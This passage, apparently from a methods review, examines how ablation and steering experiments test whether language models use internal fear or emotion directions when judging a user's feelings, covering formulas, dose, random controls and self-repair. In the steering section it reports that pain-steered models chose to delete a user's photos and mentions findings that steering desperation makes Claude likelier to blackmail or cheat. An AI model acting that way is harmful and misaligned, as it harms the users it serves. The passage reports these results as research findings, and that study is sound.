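The choice of scenarios also affects the answer. Users with a migraine or a bereavement are suffering but not necessarily afraid, whereas a threat of shutdown is a natural reason for fear. Shutdown threats alone scored +0.70 on the fear direction. A researcher who compared only those with the average for suffering users would have concluded that the direction represents the model's state rather than the user's. Some of these scores may also reflect unpleasantness rather than fear, because Tagliabue and colleagues built the direction by contrast with neutral sentences,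 so it overlaps considerably with negative emotion in general (cosine +0.68).

A cleaner comparison would vary the two states independently. The user is frightened or calm, and the assistant's situation is threatening or safe. The biopsy message gives a frightened user and a safe assistant. A cheerful administrator who mentions that the assistant will be switched off on Friday, and asks for help with a spreadsheet, gives the reverse. Suppose the average projections on a fear direction came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

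| | Assistant safe | Assistant threatened |
|---|---|---|
| User calm | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| User frightened | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The user's fear adds 0.8 in either column, and the threat to the assistant adds 0.2 in either row. This direction mostly tracks the user, so ablating it would provide little evidence about the model's representations of its own state. To look for an own-state direction, the researcher can subtract the mean activations for "safe" from those for "threatened" within each row and average the two differences, which balances out the user's fear. She then has to test the resulting direction on new conversations, measuring it both where the user speaks next and where the assistant does. If she measures it only at the start of the assistant's reply, she can't distinguish a direction for the assistant's state from one for the current speaker's.

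## Removing the representation: what ablation shows

Once a researcher has a fear direction and some evidence about whose fear it tracks, she can remove the direction while the model reads the biopsy message and check whether the model still recognises that the user is scared. This is the standard test of necessity. The result depends heavily on what she removes, what she replaces it with, and which other removal she uses for comparison.

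### The formula and its settings

The usual operation changes each activation h to

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace to remove. QQᵀh is the part of the activation h that lies in that subspace, and β is the fraction of that part to subtract, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Suppose an activation has three numbers, (5, 10, 2), and the fear direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation's score along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, so the part to remove is 11 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (6.6, 8.8, 0). Removing all of it leaves (−1.6, 1.2, 2), which has a score of 0. Removing half of it (β = 0.5) leaves (1.7, 5.6, 2), which has a score of 5.5.

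The effect of ablation depends heavily on the size of the subspace removed. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL classify photographs of faces as neutral or as showing one of six emotions. They removed either one emotion direction at a time or the whole five-dimensional span of the six directions. Accuracy was 0.993 with nothing removed.

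| Part removed | Accuracy, half removed | Accuracy, fully removed |
|---|---|---|
| One emotion direction | 0.969 | 0.946 |
| One random direction | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Span of the emotion directions | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.990 | 0.988 |

On a second set of faces, removing the whole span lowered accuracy from 0.986 to 0.781. Guessing among seven equally common answers would give 0.14, so the model kept most of its ability. Xing and colleagues conclude that the directions contribute to normal recognition but don't capture all the information the model uses for it.

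The 4.7-point loss from removing one direction is an average over all the faces and over six separate removals, so it can hide a large effect on a single emotion. If the seven classes were equally common and the whole loss fell on the emotion whose direction was removed, recognition of that emotion would drop by about 33 points. A researcher who removes a fear direction should therefore report accuracy on frightened users separately.

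She also has to choose a replacement value. A score of zero may not represent the absence of fear, since activations for ordinary messages may score well above zero. She could instead use the average score over many messages (mean replacement) or the score from another message picked at random (resampling).

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of these on one scale. It requires pairs of inputs with opposite correct answers, such as the biopsy message and the clear-scan message. If v is the value put in, m is the midpoint of the pair's two values, and Δ is the partner's value minus the original, the dose is

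λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the original value in place, −1 gives the partner's value, and 0 is halfway between them. Suppose the biopsy message scores 9 on the fear direction and the clear-scan message scores 3. Then m is 6 and Δ is −6. Replacing the biopsy message's score with an overall average of 5 is a dose of −0.33. Replacing it with a random message's score of 8 is a dose of +0.67, which barely weakens the fear signal. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2. In this example, setting the score to zero makes the biopsy message score lower on fear than the clear-scan message, which is closer to steering the model towards calm than to removing fear.

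In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the response was roughly linear for doses between −1 and +1 and levelled off outside that range. Two ablations of the same direction can therefore give different results because they use different replacement values, so a study should report the dose its replacement value corresponds to.

The choice of layers and tokens also matters. If the researcher removes the direction at one layer and only from the user's message, earlier layers may already have copied the information to the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. Removing it at every layer and token removes those copies too, but disturbs far more of the computation, including the writing of the reply. A reasonable start is to remove it from the user's message in all layers from the chosen one onwards, leave the answer tokens alone, and then test whether removing it more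 widely changes the result.

### Switching off neurons

A researcher can remove neurons, the individual units inside a layer, instead of a direction. Li, Su and colleagues (2023) used this method in an early direct test, *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*. They tested RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words and is not a chat assistant.

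They took Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions and turned each emotion into a yes-or-no task, such as whether a comment expresses remorse. They trained a prompt for each task instead of writing out the question. Each prompt was a string of 100 vectors. They adjusted these vectors until RoBERTa gave good answers, and kept the model fixed. Neither the prompt nor the answer had to contain an emotion word. Average accuracy ranged from 68% for realisation to 96% for gratitude.

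Li and colleagues next looked for neurons related to 14 attributes of emotion concepts, such as how pleasant an emotion is, how well it fits a typical fearful face, and whether the events that cause it are fair. Volunteers rated the emotions on these attributes. The researchers then fed RoBERTa each of the 27 prompts without any comment and recorded the activation of all 36,864 neurons. A neuron ranked high for pleasantness if its activation was similar for emotions that volunteers rated as similarly pleasant.

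They set the highest-ranked neurons for one attribute to zero, using between 1,500 and 6,000 neurons, and ran the tasks again. As a control, they set the same number of random neurons to zero. For 12 of the 14 attributes, removing the attribute's neurons reduced accuracy significantly more than removing random ones, for at least some numbers of neurons. The effect was clearest at 4,000 neurons, about 11% of the total. At that number, the attributes that mattered most to RoBERTa's performance also tended to best explain people's judgments of how similar emotions are, with an average correlation of 0.47.

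This result supports the claim that RoBERTa uses knowledge of emotion concepts when it infers emotions. The only answers were "yes" and "no", so it is hard to attribute the drop to the model losing words like "remorse".

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether language alone can teach emotion concepts, without a body or senses. They didn't set out to show that the model uses a state of its own, and the experiment doesn't show it. They say their evidence doesn't require experiential feelings. RoBERTa wasn't taking part in a conversation, and nobody tested whether the neurons respond to the model's own situation. One of the two attributes that had no effect was how far an event relates to the self, but it comes from people's ratings of events in their own lives, so it doesn't measure how events relate to the model.

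Even the narrower conclusion is open to some doubt. The researchers selected the neurons by their response to the prompts, which specify the emotion to look for. Switching those neurons off may have left RoBERTa able to read the comment but unable to identify which emotion the prompt specified. All 27 tasks also concern emotion, so the drop could be part of a wider loss that affects unrelated tasks too. The random neurons used for comparison match the attribute neurons only in number. Neurons that track differences among the prompts must vary in activity, but many random neurons may be barely active, so setting them to zero would change little.

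In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) report a more specific pattern in three models that process speech. Switching off the neurons selected for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion and largely spared the others. General damage would not normally produce that pattern, but the pattern doesn't show whose emotion the neurons represent.

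Some ablations of emotion neurons measure only the effect on the emotion representation. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), the researchers zeroed up to 128 neurons per layer and measured how far the activation at the last token still extended along an emotion direction. The score fell sharply after the first two to four neurons and then levelled off. This helps to locate the neurons that produce the representation, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that representation to judge what anybody feels.

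### How large should the comparison be?

Most ablation studies compare removing an emotion subspace with removing a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* shows why this comparison is not enough. Khan and colleagues removed the seven-dimensional span of their eight emotion directions from Qwen2.5 models while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. They intervened at one layer and only on the tweet's tokens. The model's answer was whichever of the words "positive" and "negative" it assigned the higher probability.

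The 0.5B model got 87.17% of 600 tweets right without intervention. Completely removing the emotion subspace lowered accuracy by 9.33 percentage points, or 56 tweets. Removing a random seven-dimensional subspace lowered it by 0.78 points on average, or about 5 tweets, so the emotion subspace looks about twelve times as important.

However, removing the emotion subspace disturbed the model more than removing a random one. Khan and colleagues measured the energy of each change, which is its squared length divided by that of the original activation. Removing the emotion subspace changed 4.66% of the energy, six times the 0.77% changed by removing a random subspace, which was close to the 0.78% expected for a random subspace of that size. If damage grew in proportion to energy, a random removal as large as the emotion removal would cost about 0.78 × 4.66/0.77 = 4.7 points, half of what the emotion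 removal cost. Damage need not grow that way, but the twelve-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference.

Khan and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they lowered β separately for each tweet until removing the emotion subspace changed only as much energy as removing a random one. Accuracy fell to 84.00%, 2.39 points lower than the 86.39% for random removal (95% interval for the difference 1.21 to 3.67). So removing part of the emotion subspace reduces accuracy more than a random removal that changes the same amount of energy.

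But this test removes much less of the representation. Energy grows with the square of β, so matching requires β² to be about 0.77/4.66 = 0.165, and β to be about 0.41. Roughly 60% of the emotion component therefore remained. A joyful tweet still scored higher on joy than an angry tweet, and later layers could still use the smaller difference. The matched test is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do without the representation, and it doesn't show how much of the 9.33-point loss was specific to emotion.

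The table gives the results for both models on the tweets, with raw and denoised directions. The share removed after matching is an estimate from the average energies.

| Model and directions | Loss from full removal (points) | Energy changed | Share removed after matching | Excess loss after matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, raw | 9.33 | 4.66% | 41% | 2.39 |
| 0.5B, denoised | 8.67 | 6.70% | 34% | 2.23 |
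| 3B, raw | 9.67 | 8.10% | 21% | 1.10 |
| 3B, denoised | 7.00 | 3.93% | 30% | 1.19 |

After matching, the excess loss in the 3B model is only about half that in the 0.5B model, but this does not show that the larger model relies less on these directions. Random removal changed only 0.35% of the energy in the 3B model, so the matched test removed only a fifth to a third of the emotion component. Full removal harmed the two models about equally.

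A better complement would be to keep full removal and compare it with removing a larger random subspace. In the 0.5B model, a random subspace of about 42 dimensions would contain 4.66% of the energy, and in the 3B model about 166 dimensions would contain 8.10%. The ranks would no longer be equal, so this control should accompany the equal-rank comparison. Another useful control would be to remove seven directions along which ordinary activations vary strongly but which are unrelated to emotion, such as directions for topic. Khan and colleagues recommend such controls, which they call data-aligned.

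There are also statistical reasons for caution. All four effects on tweets remained significant after correction for eight comparisons, but the two for the 3B model were barely significant, with p-values of 0.042 and 0.048. Stricter confidence intervals excluded zero only for the 0.5B model. The researchers had also inspected these tweets earlier in the project, and they call the analysis exploratory.

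On sentences from film reviews, the excess losses ranged from 0.15 to 0.66 points, the largest equal to four of the 600 sentences, and none remained significant after the correction. On a separate sample of reviews, fully removing the raw subspace from the 3B model lowered accuracy by 4.17 points, while fully removing the denoised one lowered it by 0.33, although both contain about 41% of the sentiment direction. Most of the larger loss may therefore have come from damage to features that emotional and neutral text share.

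All of this concerns the sentiment of a text, not what a user feels. For example, a user who writes "Finally got my results, only took them nine weeks" may be relieved, even though the message is negative. A model could classify such messages as positive or negative without attributing any emotion to their writers.

### Amnesic probing and concept erasure

Before the work on emotions, Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing, which deletes information from a model to see whether the model needs it, and applied the method to grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) describes the method in four steps. The researcher uses a probe to confirm that the model contains the information, removes the information and measures the drop in task performance, compares that drop with the one from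 removing an equal number of random directions, and puts the information back to see whether performance recovers.

The outcome depends on how the researcher removes the representation, a problem studied in the field of concept erasure. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in which a researcher trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions it relies on, and repeats the process on what is left until new classifiers fail. Mean projection is simpler. For each class, it removes only the direction that runs from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE, published in 2023, provably removes all the information about the property that a linear classifier could use.

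Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT, an early language model. In one experiment, they removed information about each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, a property with 41 classes. Before the removal, BERT predicted words with 94.12% accuracy.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after targeted removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
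| INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |

The fall from 94% to 9% does not show that BERT depends on grammar, because random removal did even more damage. INLP failed this comparison for two of the three grammatical properties tested, while the other methods passed it for all three. A study of emotion runs the same risk if it keeps removing directions until no probe can detect fear, because by then the researcher may have removed so much else that the model can barely process text.

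The last step of amnesic probing, giving the erased information back to the model, doesn't carry over well to emotion attribution. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave BERT the correct grammatical labels after mean projection or LEACE, its word-prediction accuracy rose to about 97%. This is informative because predicting a word is a different task from naming its grammatical role. But if a researcher erases the model's representation of the user's fear and then gives it the label "frightened", she has given it the answer to the question she is testing.

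Removing a particular representation while leaving other information about the user's emotion available is a more useful test than erasing all of that information. If a method removed every trace of what the user feels, the model could no longer attribute emotions correctly, however it represents emotions internally. That would show only that the model needs information about the user's emotion to describe it, not whether it relies on the particular representation.

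### When a drop misleads

The best-known cause of false positives is general damage to the model. The model may fail to recognise the user's fear because it can no longer track the biopsy, the writer or the question. Random controls can detect some of this damage, but not if they disturb the model less than the targeted removal does.

Overlap between representations can also produce a false positive. Khan and colleagues' emotion subspace contains much of the sentiment direction, so removing it also removes much of the information that distinguishes positive from negative text. A fear direction may similarly overlap with directions for danger, illness or urgency. If ablation removes the information that a suspicious mass on the pancreas is serious, the model will probably stop describing the user as scared, even if that description never depended on a representation of fear.

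Removing an emotion direction may also stop the model from producing the words it needs to answer, even if the direction was not found just before the reply. Xing and colleagues took their directions from activations averaged over whole images, but when they translated the directions directly into output words, the highest-scoring words usually described the emotion. Removing the direction only from the user's message reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the altered activations still influence everything that follows.

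### When no drop misleads

An ablation can also fail to detect a representation that the model uses. The simplest reason is that the information exists in more than one place. In the biopsy message, the mass, the wait until Thursday and the sleepless nights each suggest fear, and the model may represent them along different directions or at different tokens, so removing one would leave the others.

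Linear methods can also miss some traces. Suppose frightened messages score either −2 or +2 along some direction, equally often, while calm messages score 0. Both groups average 0, so comparing averages reveals no difference, and no single threshold separates them. A later layer could still separate them by the score's absolute value. LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover information in this form.

Self-repair is harder to deal with. When a researcher removes one component, others sometimes change their output, partly compensating for the loss. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in 2023. The standard example is GPT-2 small completing a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, are largely responsible for the model's answer, "Mary".

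*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changed the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

They address this by measuring each candidate component's importance twice, in the intact model and after removing the main components, and looking for those whose importance grows. This ranking picked out the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The result depended on removing the right heads, since the AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

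The same logic could apply to fear and danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a fear direction lowers emotion attribution by 3 points, removing a "medical emergency" direction lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 30. Removing the emergency direction then lowers attribution by 2 points in the intact model but by 27 once the fear direction has been removed. The model would have two routes to "You sound scared", each nearly sufficient alone. A researcher who removed only the fear direction would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters. A researcher who removed both would still have to check that removing the fear direction together with an unrelated direction does not also lower attribution by 30 points.

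Researchers disagree about why models appear to compensate when a component is removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of the components that seem to compensate, which they call counterweights, were already active and opposing the main one. Suppose the main component adds 5 points to the right answer's score and a counterweight subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If the counterweight's output is proportional to the main component's signal, removing that signal removes both effects, so the score falls by 3 points instead of 5. The 2-point difference comes from losing the counterweight's subtraction, though it can look as if another component has compensated.

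Their evidence comes from four models judging whether statements are true. Of 81 internal directions that the main component could influence, 68 responded to it in proportion to its signal, and 52 of those worked against it. They selected directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights.

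A model may also have backups for the component being removed. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers took the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and removed ten of its information-retrieving heads, one at a time. The backup heads responded more strongly, while the heads that normally suppress copying lost nearly all of their effect.

The two explanations affect a claim of necessity differently. With a counterweight, the 3-point loss correctly measures the main component's net effect, because the counterweight was already cancelling 2 of its 5 points. With a dormant backup, a small loss shows that the model can manage without the main component, but not that it normally does. These experiments cover names, facts and retrieval, and none of them measures self-repair in emotion attribution. Compensation is probably at least as much of a problem there, since a message like the one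 about the biopsy contains so many cues to fear.

### Controls for an ablation claim

Before looking at the model's answers, the researcher should check what the ablation removed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues trained new probes on the altered activations to confirm that the property was no longer detectable. For emotion attribution, the researcher should also train probes for facts that the ablation should leave intact, such as who is ill and when the biopsy is. If those facts are no longer detectable either, the ablation removed more than information about fear. A nonlinear probe can check whether information about fear remains in a form that linear probes miss.

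The comparison removals should include random subspaces of equal rank and random subspaces that change equal energy under full removal. A claim of specificity also requires removing the directions for other emotions, general unpleasantness and medical danger. It is better to test several values of β, because a loss that grows steadily with β is easier to interpret than a sudden collapse at full removal. Zero may be an extreme value, so the test should be repeated with mean replacement.

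She also needs a non-emotional judgement about the same user. After the biopsy message, the model could say whether the user has had her diagnosis yet, or whether she is writing about herself or a relative. If those answers get worse along with the emotional ones, the model is probably reading the whole message less well. The non-emotional question must be about as hard as the emotional one. Even a badly damaged model may correctly answer an easy question, such as the day of the biopsy, and the loss will then look specific to emotion when it isn't. When Xing and colleagues added emotion directions, they included a control of this kind by asking about the person's gender. They don't report it for removal, so their ablation shows a larger effect than a random ablation of the same rank, but doesn't show that the effect is confined to emotion.

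The answer format should not require emotion words. One option is to use Li and colleagues' trained prompts with yes-or-no answers. Another is to show the model two further messages and ask which writer feels more like the first user, so that it only has to answer A or B. Listing "A: scared, B: relieved" is weaker because the ablation may interfere with how the model reads the options, but the researcher can prevent this by restricting the removal to the tokens of the user's message. She could also measure attribution indirectly by having the model choose between a reply that offers reassurance and one that offers congratulations, though this choice may also depend on habits from training.

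If attribution still works after all this, she should try removing the fear direction together with its likely backups before concluding that the model doesn't need it. Six hundred messages may also be too few, since a difference of one percentage point would be only six messages.

To test whether the model uses its own state to read the user, a researcher has to remove a direction that tracks the assistant's situation and confirm with a probe that the user's fear is still as easy to detect as before. If the model then attributed less fear to the user, that would be evidence that it does. Li, Khan, Zhao, Xing and their colleagues all removed representations of emotion concepts or of emotion in the input, and none of them removed a direction that tracks the assistant's own state.

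## Adding the representation: what steering shows

If steering with a fear direction makes the model answer that the user with the parking permit is afraid, the direction can change the model's answers about a user. But steering may have made "afraid" a more likely answer regardless of whom the question was about, without changing the model's reading of this user's emotions.

### The formula and its settings

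*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses a version of the formula that makes the strength explicit:

h′ = h + sη‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the activation at one token, ‖h‖ is its length, and v/‖v‖ is the chosen direction scaled to length 1. The sign s is +1 or −1, and η is the strength as a share of the activation's length. Take the activation (5, 10, 2) from the ablation example, whose length is about 11.4, and the fear direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). At a strength of 5%, the researcher adds 0.57 times the direction, which gives (5.34, 10.45, 2) and raises the fear score from 11 to 11.57. If the biopsy message and the clear-scan message differ by 6 on this score, the increase is about a tenth of that difference. Both the share of the activation's length and the share of the difference between messages are worth reporting, because a change that is small relative to the whole activation can still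 move the score far outside the range of ordinary messages.

Studies measure steering strength in different ways. Khan and colleagues added vectors at most 5% as long as the activation. Tagliabue and colleagues multiplied their pain direction by a coefficient and chose the layer so that a coefficient of 1 added a vector about 60% as long as the activation, about twelve times Khan and colleagues' maximum.

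The best layer for reading a direction may be a poor one for adding it. At the layer where Tagliabue and colleagues extracted the pain direction, the direction was about 10% as long as the activation. They judged the direction too weak and the layer too late to change the text, so they moved to an earlier layer. Khan and colleagues detected effects at lower strengths, but they measured probabilities, which can shift without changing the output text. The layer may also affect whether steering increases or decreases the emotion. Camporese, in *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, a personal blog post about Qwen3-8B, reports that steering towards positive emotion works at layers 12 to 16 and collapses or inverts elsewhere, while steering towards negative emotion works over a wider range. A researcher who tried only one layer could conclude that a fear direction makes the model see less fear.

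The choice of which tokens to steer matters most for emotion attribution. If the researcher steers while the model writes its reply, steering directly affects the words of the answer. If the researcher steers only the user's message, as Khan and colleagues did with their texts, the effect must at least pass through later processing.

Steering both ways also helps. Khan and colleagues calculated the response as half the difference between the results of adding and subtracting a direction. If adding it moves a measure by +0.9 and subtracting it moves the measure by −0.3, the response is 0.6. The remaining +0.3 occurs whether the direction is added or subtracted, and may only reflect disturbance.

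### Fifty random directions

Khan and colleagues steered their two Qwen2.5 models with a valence direction, which runs from the average of four unpleasant emotions to the average of four pleasant ones. They measured the sentiment margin, the log-probability of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative". For comparison, they also steered with their sentiment direction and 50 random directions at the same strength. The table gives the responses at 5% strength.

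| Model and texts | Raw valence | Denoised valence | Sentiment | Median random | Strongest random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.398 | 0.057 | 0.187 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.276 | 1.214 | 1.305 | 0.136 | 0.590 |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.101 | 0.799 | 1.185 | 0.042 | 0.219 |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.342 | 1.208 | 2.326 | 0.140 | 0.473 |

On tweets, a log-odds shift of 1.214 in the 3B model multiplies the odds of "positive" against "negative" by about 3.4. The raw direction produces a shift of 0.276, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, and the strongest random direction produces a shift of 0.590, which multiplies them by 1.8.

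The raw direction had twice the effect of the median random direction, so a researcher who had tested one typical random direction would have reported that the emotion direction works and the control doesn't. Yet at least one of the 50 random directions had more than twice the raw direction's effect. An effect of about that size is expected among 50 directions if random effects follow a bell curve around zero, because a median size of 0.136 implies a standard deviation of about 0.20, and the strongest of 50 should then be near 0.5. On that estimate, roughly one random direction in six would have a larger effect than the raw valence direction, while the denoised direction's effect is six standard deviations from zero.

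A steering study needs to compare the emotion direction with many random vectors, because a single one can't show where the emotion direction falls in the distribution of their effects. Even 50 is a modest number, since an emotion direction no different from the random ones would still have the largest effect one time in 51.

Tagliabue and colleagues ran into the same problem in an experiment where a steered model had to choose between two buttons, one of them harmful. Compared with ten pooled random directions, the pain direction looked distinctive on all five buttons that promised relief but made things worse for someone. When they tried 100 individual random directions on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 22 matched or exceeded the pain direction on those buttons overall. On the mildest button, which only made the model's next answer worse, the pain direction was close to the median of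 the random directions (26.5% against 24.4%).

Random directions are also fairly easy to outperform. In the 3B model, the denoised valence direction has a cosine of 0.664 with the sentiment direction for tweets. If the response is linear, that overlap alone contributes 0.664 × 1.305 = 0.87 of the 1.214 effect. Adding sentiment could therefore account for more than two thirds of the effect, and the test measures only sentiment.

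### Sensitivity is not reliance

Even the denoised result doesn't show that the model uses the valence direction when nobody is steering it, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. For small doses, the steering effect is the slope of the answer along the direction multiplied by the amount added. What the direction contributes to ordinary answers is the same slope multiplied by how much ordinary messages differ along it. The researcher chooses the first amount, but the second depends on the users. With invented numbers:

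| Direction | Effect of adding 1 unit | Natural difference between frightened and calm messages | Contribution to ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

Steering would make A appear four times as important as B, although B contributes five times as much when the model reads real messages. Steering A could have a large effect even if A's natural difference were zero.

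Tagliabue and colleagues found an example of this gap. In 75% of trials under pain steering, the 32B model chose a button that "permanently deletes the user's poems and the photos of their children" over a switch connected to nothing. It did so in 13% of trials under random directions and 0% without steering. They then replayed 140 conversations in which the user gaslights, insults or dismisses the model. Such conversations activate the pain direction without any steering, but the model chose the deletion in none of 560 choices. Perhaps the natural activation is too weak, or other parts of the model suppress its effect. Either way, the model's behaviour under steering was a poor predictor of what it did when the same direction activated naturally. The same caution applies to findings such as Anthropic's that steering desperation makes Claude more likely to blackmail someone or cheat.

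### Readier to say "afraid"

Emotion attribution has a more specific confound, which is that steering with a genuine fear direction may make the model say "afraid" about anyone. Comparing the results with those from random directions does not remove this confound, however many are tested.

This result is expected from simple algebra. Suppose the later layers compute a score for "afraid" from an activation h as a weighted sum, w·h. Let h₁ come from a frightened user and h₂ from a calm one, and add the same vector a to both. The gap between their scores is then w·(h₁ + a) − w·(h₂ + a) = w·(h₁ − h₂), the same as before. Real models aren't linear, but to the extent that they behave linearly at the dose used, uniform steering raises every user's score by the same amount, so it cannot help the model tell users apart. Ablation can change the gap because it removes part of h₁ − h₂.

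Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory. A hit is a frightened user whom the model calls afraid, and a false alarm is a calm user whom it calls afraid. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The following figures are invented.

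| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 |
| After steering towards fear | 95% | 36% | 1.64 + 0.36 = 2.00 |

Steering reduces the number of correct answers from 170 to 159 across 100 frightened and 100 calm users, though a test with only frightened users would show a 15-point improvement. The drop in d′ could easily be noise, since with 200 users each estimate has a standard error of more than 0.2. Steering lowered the criterion, the amount of evidence it takes for the model to answer "afraid". If only the criterion had moved, 95% hits would have come with 32% false alarms, close to the 36% here. A real improvement would look more like 95% hits with false alarms still at 10%, for a d′ of 2.93.

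Testing on ambiguous messages doesn't show whether a model has taken on fear or is just biased toward answering "afraid", because both predict a larger shift in unclear cases. For example, adding 1.2 to the log-odds of "afraid" takes a message from 50% to 77%, while one that starts at 95% has less room to rise and only reaches 98%.

Steering can also make a model less sure of everything, which would push a 10% answer and a 90% answer towards 50%. A researcher who looked only at calm users would see the model's ratings of their fear rise and attribute this to the emotion the direction represents. To check for this, she can apply the same steering to questions unrelated to emotion, whose answers start at the same probabilities, and see whether those answers shift as much.

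The closest published example of an answer bias comes from the button experiment. Offered a choice between deleting the user's photos and deleting the spam folder, the pain-steered 32B model chose the photos 94% of the time, against 0% without steering. To check whether this reflected a preference for harm, Tagliabue and colleagues asked the model which button would be "better" to press and, separately, which would be "worse". Across four such pairs, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse, as a model that preferred harm would. Steering had made the model more likely to name the harmful option, whichever question it was asked. The same check would suit emotion attribution well. If a steered model names the same user when asked who is more frightened and who is calmer, the result is evidence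 of an answer bias rather than of how the model reads people.

### Dose and coherence

Stronger steering makes an effect easier to see, but also more likely to come from damage to the model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* shows how uneven that damage can be. The researchers told Llama-3-70B-Instruct to "Write one sentence." and steered it along the line that best separates joy from anger, at every token and at three of its 80 layers. They chose the layers where a probe's accuracy rose most from one layer to the next. In half the conditions they steered directly from one emotion to the other, and in the rest they combined a step to neutral with a step from neutral to the target emotion. Three people then rated 20 sentences per condition from 1 to 10, without knowing which condition each sentence came from.

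| Steering | Coherence | Pleasantness | Recognisable words | Expletives among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards joy, direct | 8.68 | 7.88 | 100% | 0% |
| Towards joy, through neutral | 8.22 | 6.70 | 99% | 0% |
| Towards anger, direct | 2.47 | 1.07 | 46% | 41% |
| Towards anger, through neutral | 2.40 | 1.08 | 53% | 43% |

At the same strength setting, steering towards anger produced mostly garbled swearing, while steering the opposite way produced readable sentences. Vectors of the same length can therefore do different amounts of damage, even along one line, which is a problem for any comparison that matches only length. The researchers suspect that steering towards anger pushed the activations into a region they had never reached before. Going through neutral was meant to prevent that, but raters found the resulting sentences no more coherent.

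The study can't show how much of this is specific to emotion, because it had no unsteered condition and none steered with a random direction. The joyful sentences scored 8.68 for coherence, but there are no unsteered sentences to compare them with. The sampling settings, which strongly penalised repeated words, may also have lowered that score. The researchers ran automatic quality filters before the rating, so the raw output may have been worse than the table suggests. Still, a six-point gap in pleasantness is hard to dismiss as evidence that steering changes the tone of text. These results are also a reason not to score emotion attribution by keyword, since a reply made of fragments and the word "terrified" would count as a correct reading of a frightened user.

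Tagliabue and colleagues varied the dose more systematically. They gave 25 models 50 neutral prompts, such as putting receipts in a drawer, each ending in "I feel:", and steered with coefficients from −2 to +3. Negative doses produced a mixture of calm and worried statements. From +0.5 the models wrote about being trapped or suffocating, then about being worthless and a failure, and at the highest doses most of them repeated themselves or wrote nonsense. The order was the same in every model, but the doses were not. Some models became incoherent at +1 and others only at +2 or +3, even though the researchers had matched the dose to the length of the activations, so each model needs its own dose curve.

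In the button experiment, the usable range of doses was narrow. At half the chosen dose, most choices stayed close to the unsteered ones. At 1.5 times the chosen dose, the pattern reversed depending on which button came first, so the model was no longer responding to what the buttons did.

A check of general ability has to resemble the experiment's task. The steered 32B model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering, and 99.6% of simple two-option questions. The steered 72B model answered only 76.5% of the two-option questions correctly, down from 100% without steering. Since the experiment consists of two-option choices, its results for the 72B model deserve less weight.

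### One vector, four tasks

All this assumes that adding more of a fear direction means more fear. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a note by Hewitt (2026), reports a counterexample. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that, at each of four lengths, steers a language model towards a different task and not the other three. One of the tasks is writing in a negative tone. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

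The first result contradicts the idea that a vector's length along a direction represents a feature's intensity. The second contradicts the idea that adding two vectors combines their meanings. If a fear direction behaved like Hewitt's vector, we could infer nothing about its effect at one strength from a test at another, and "the fear direction" would be a misleading name because vectors along it would represent fear only at certain lengths.

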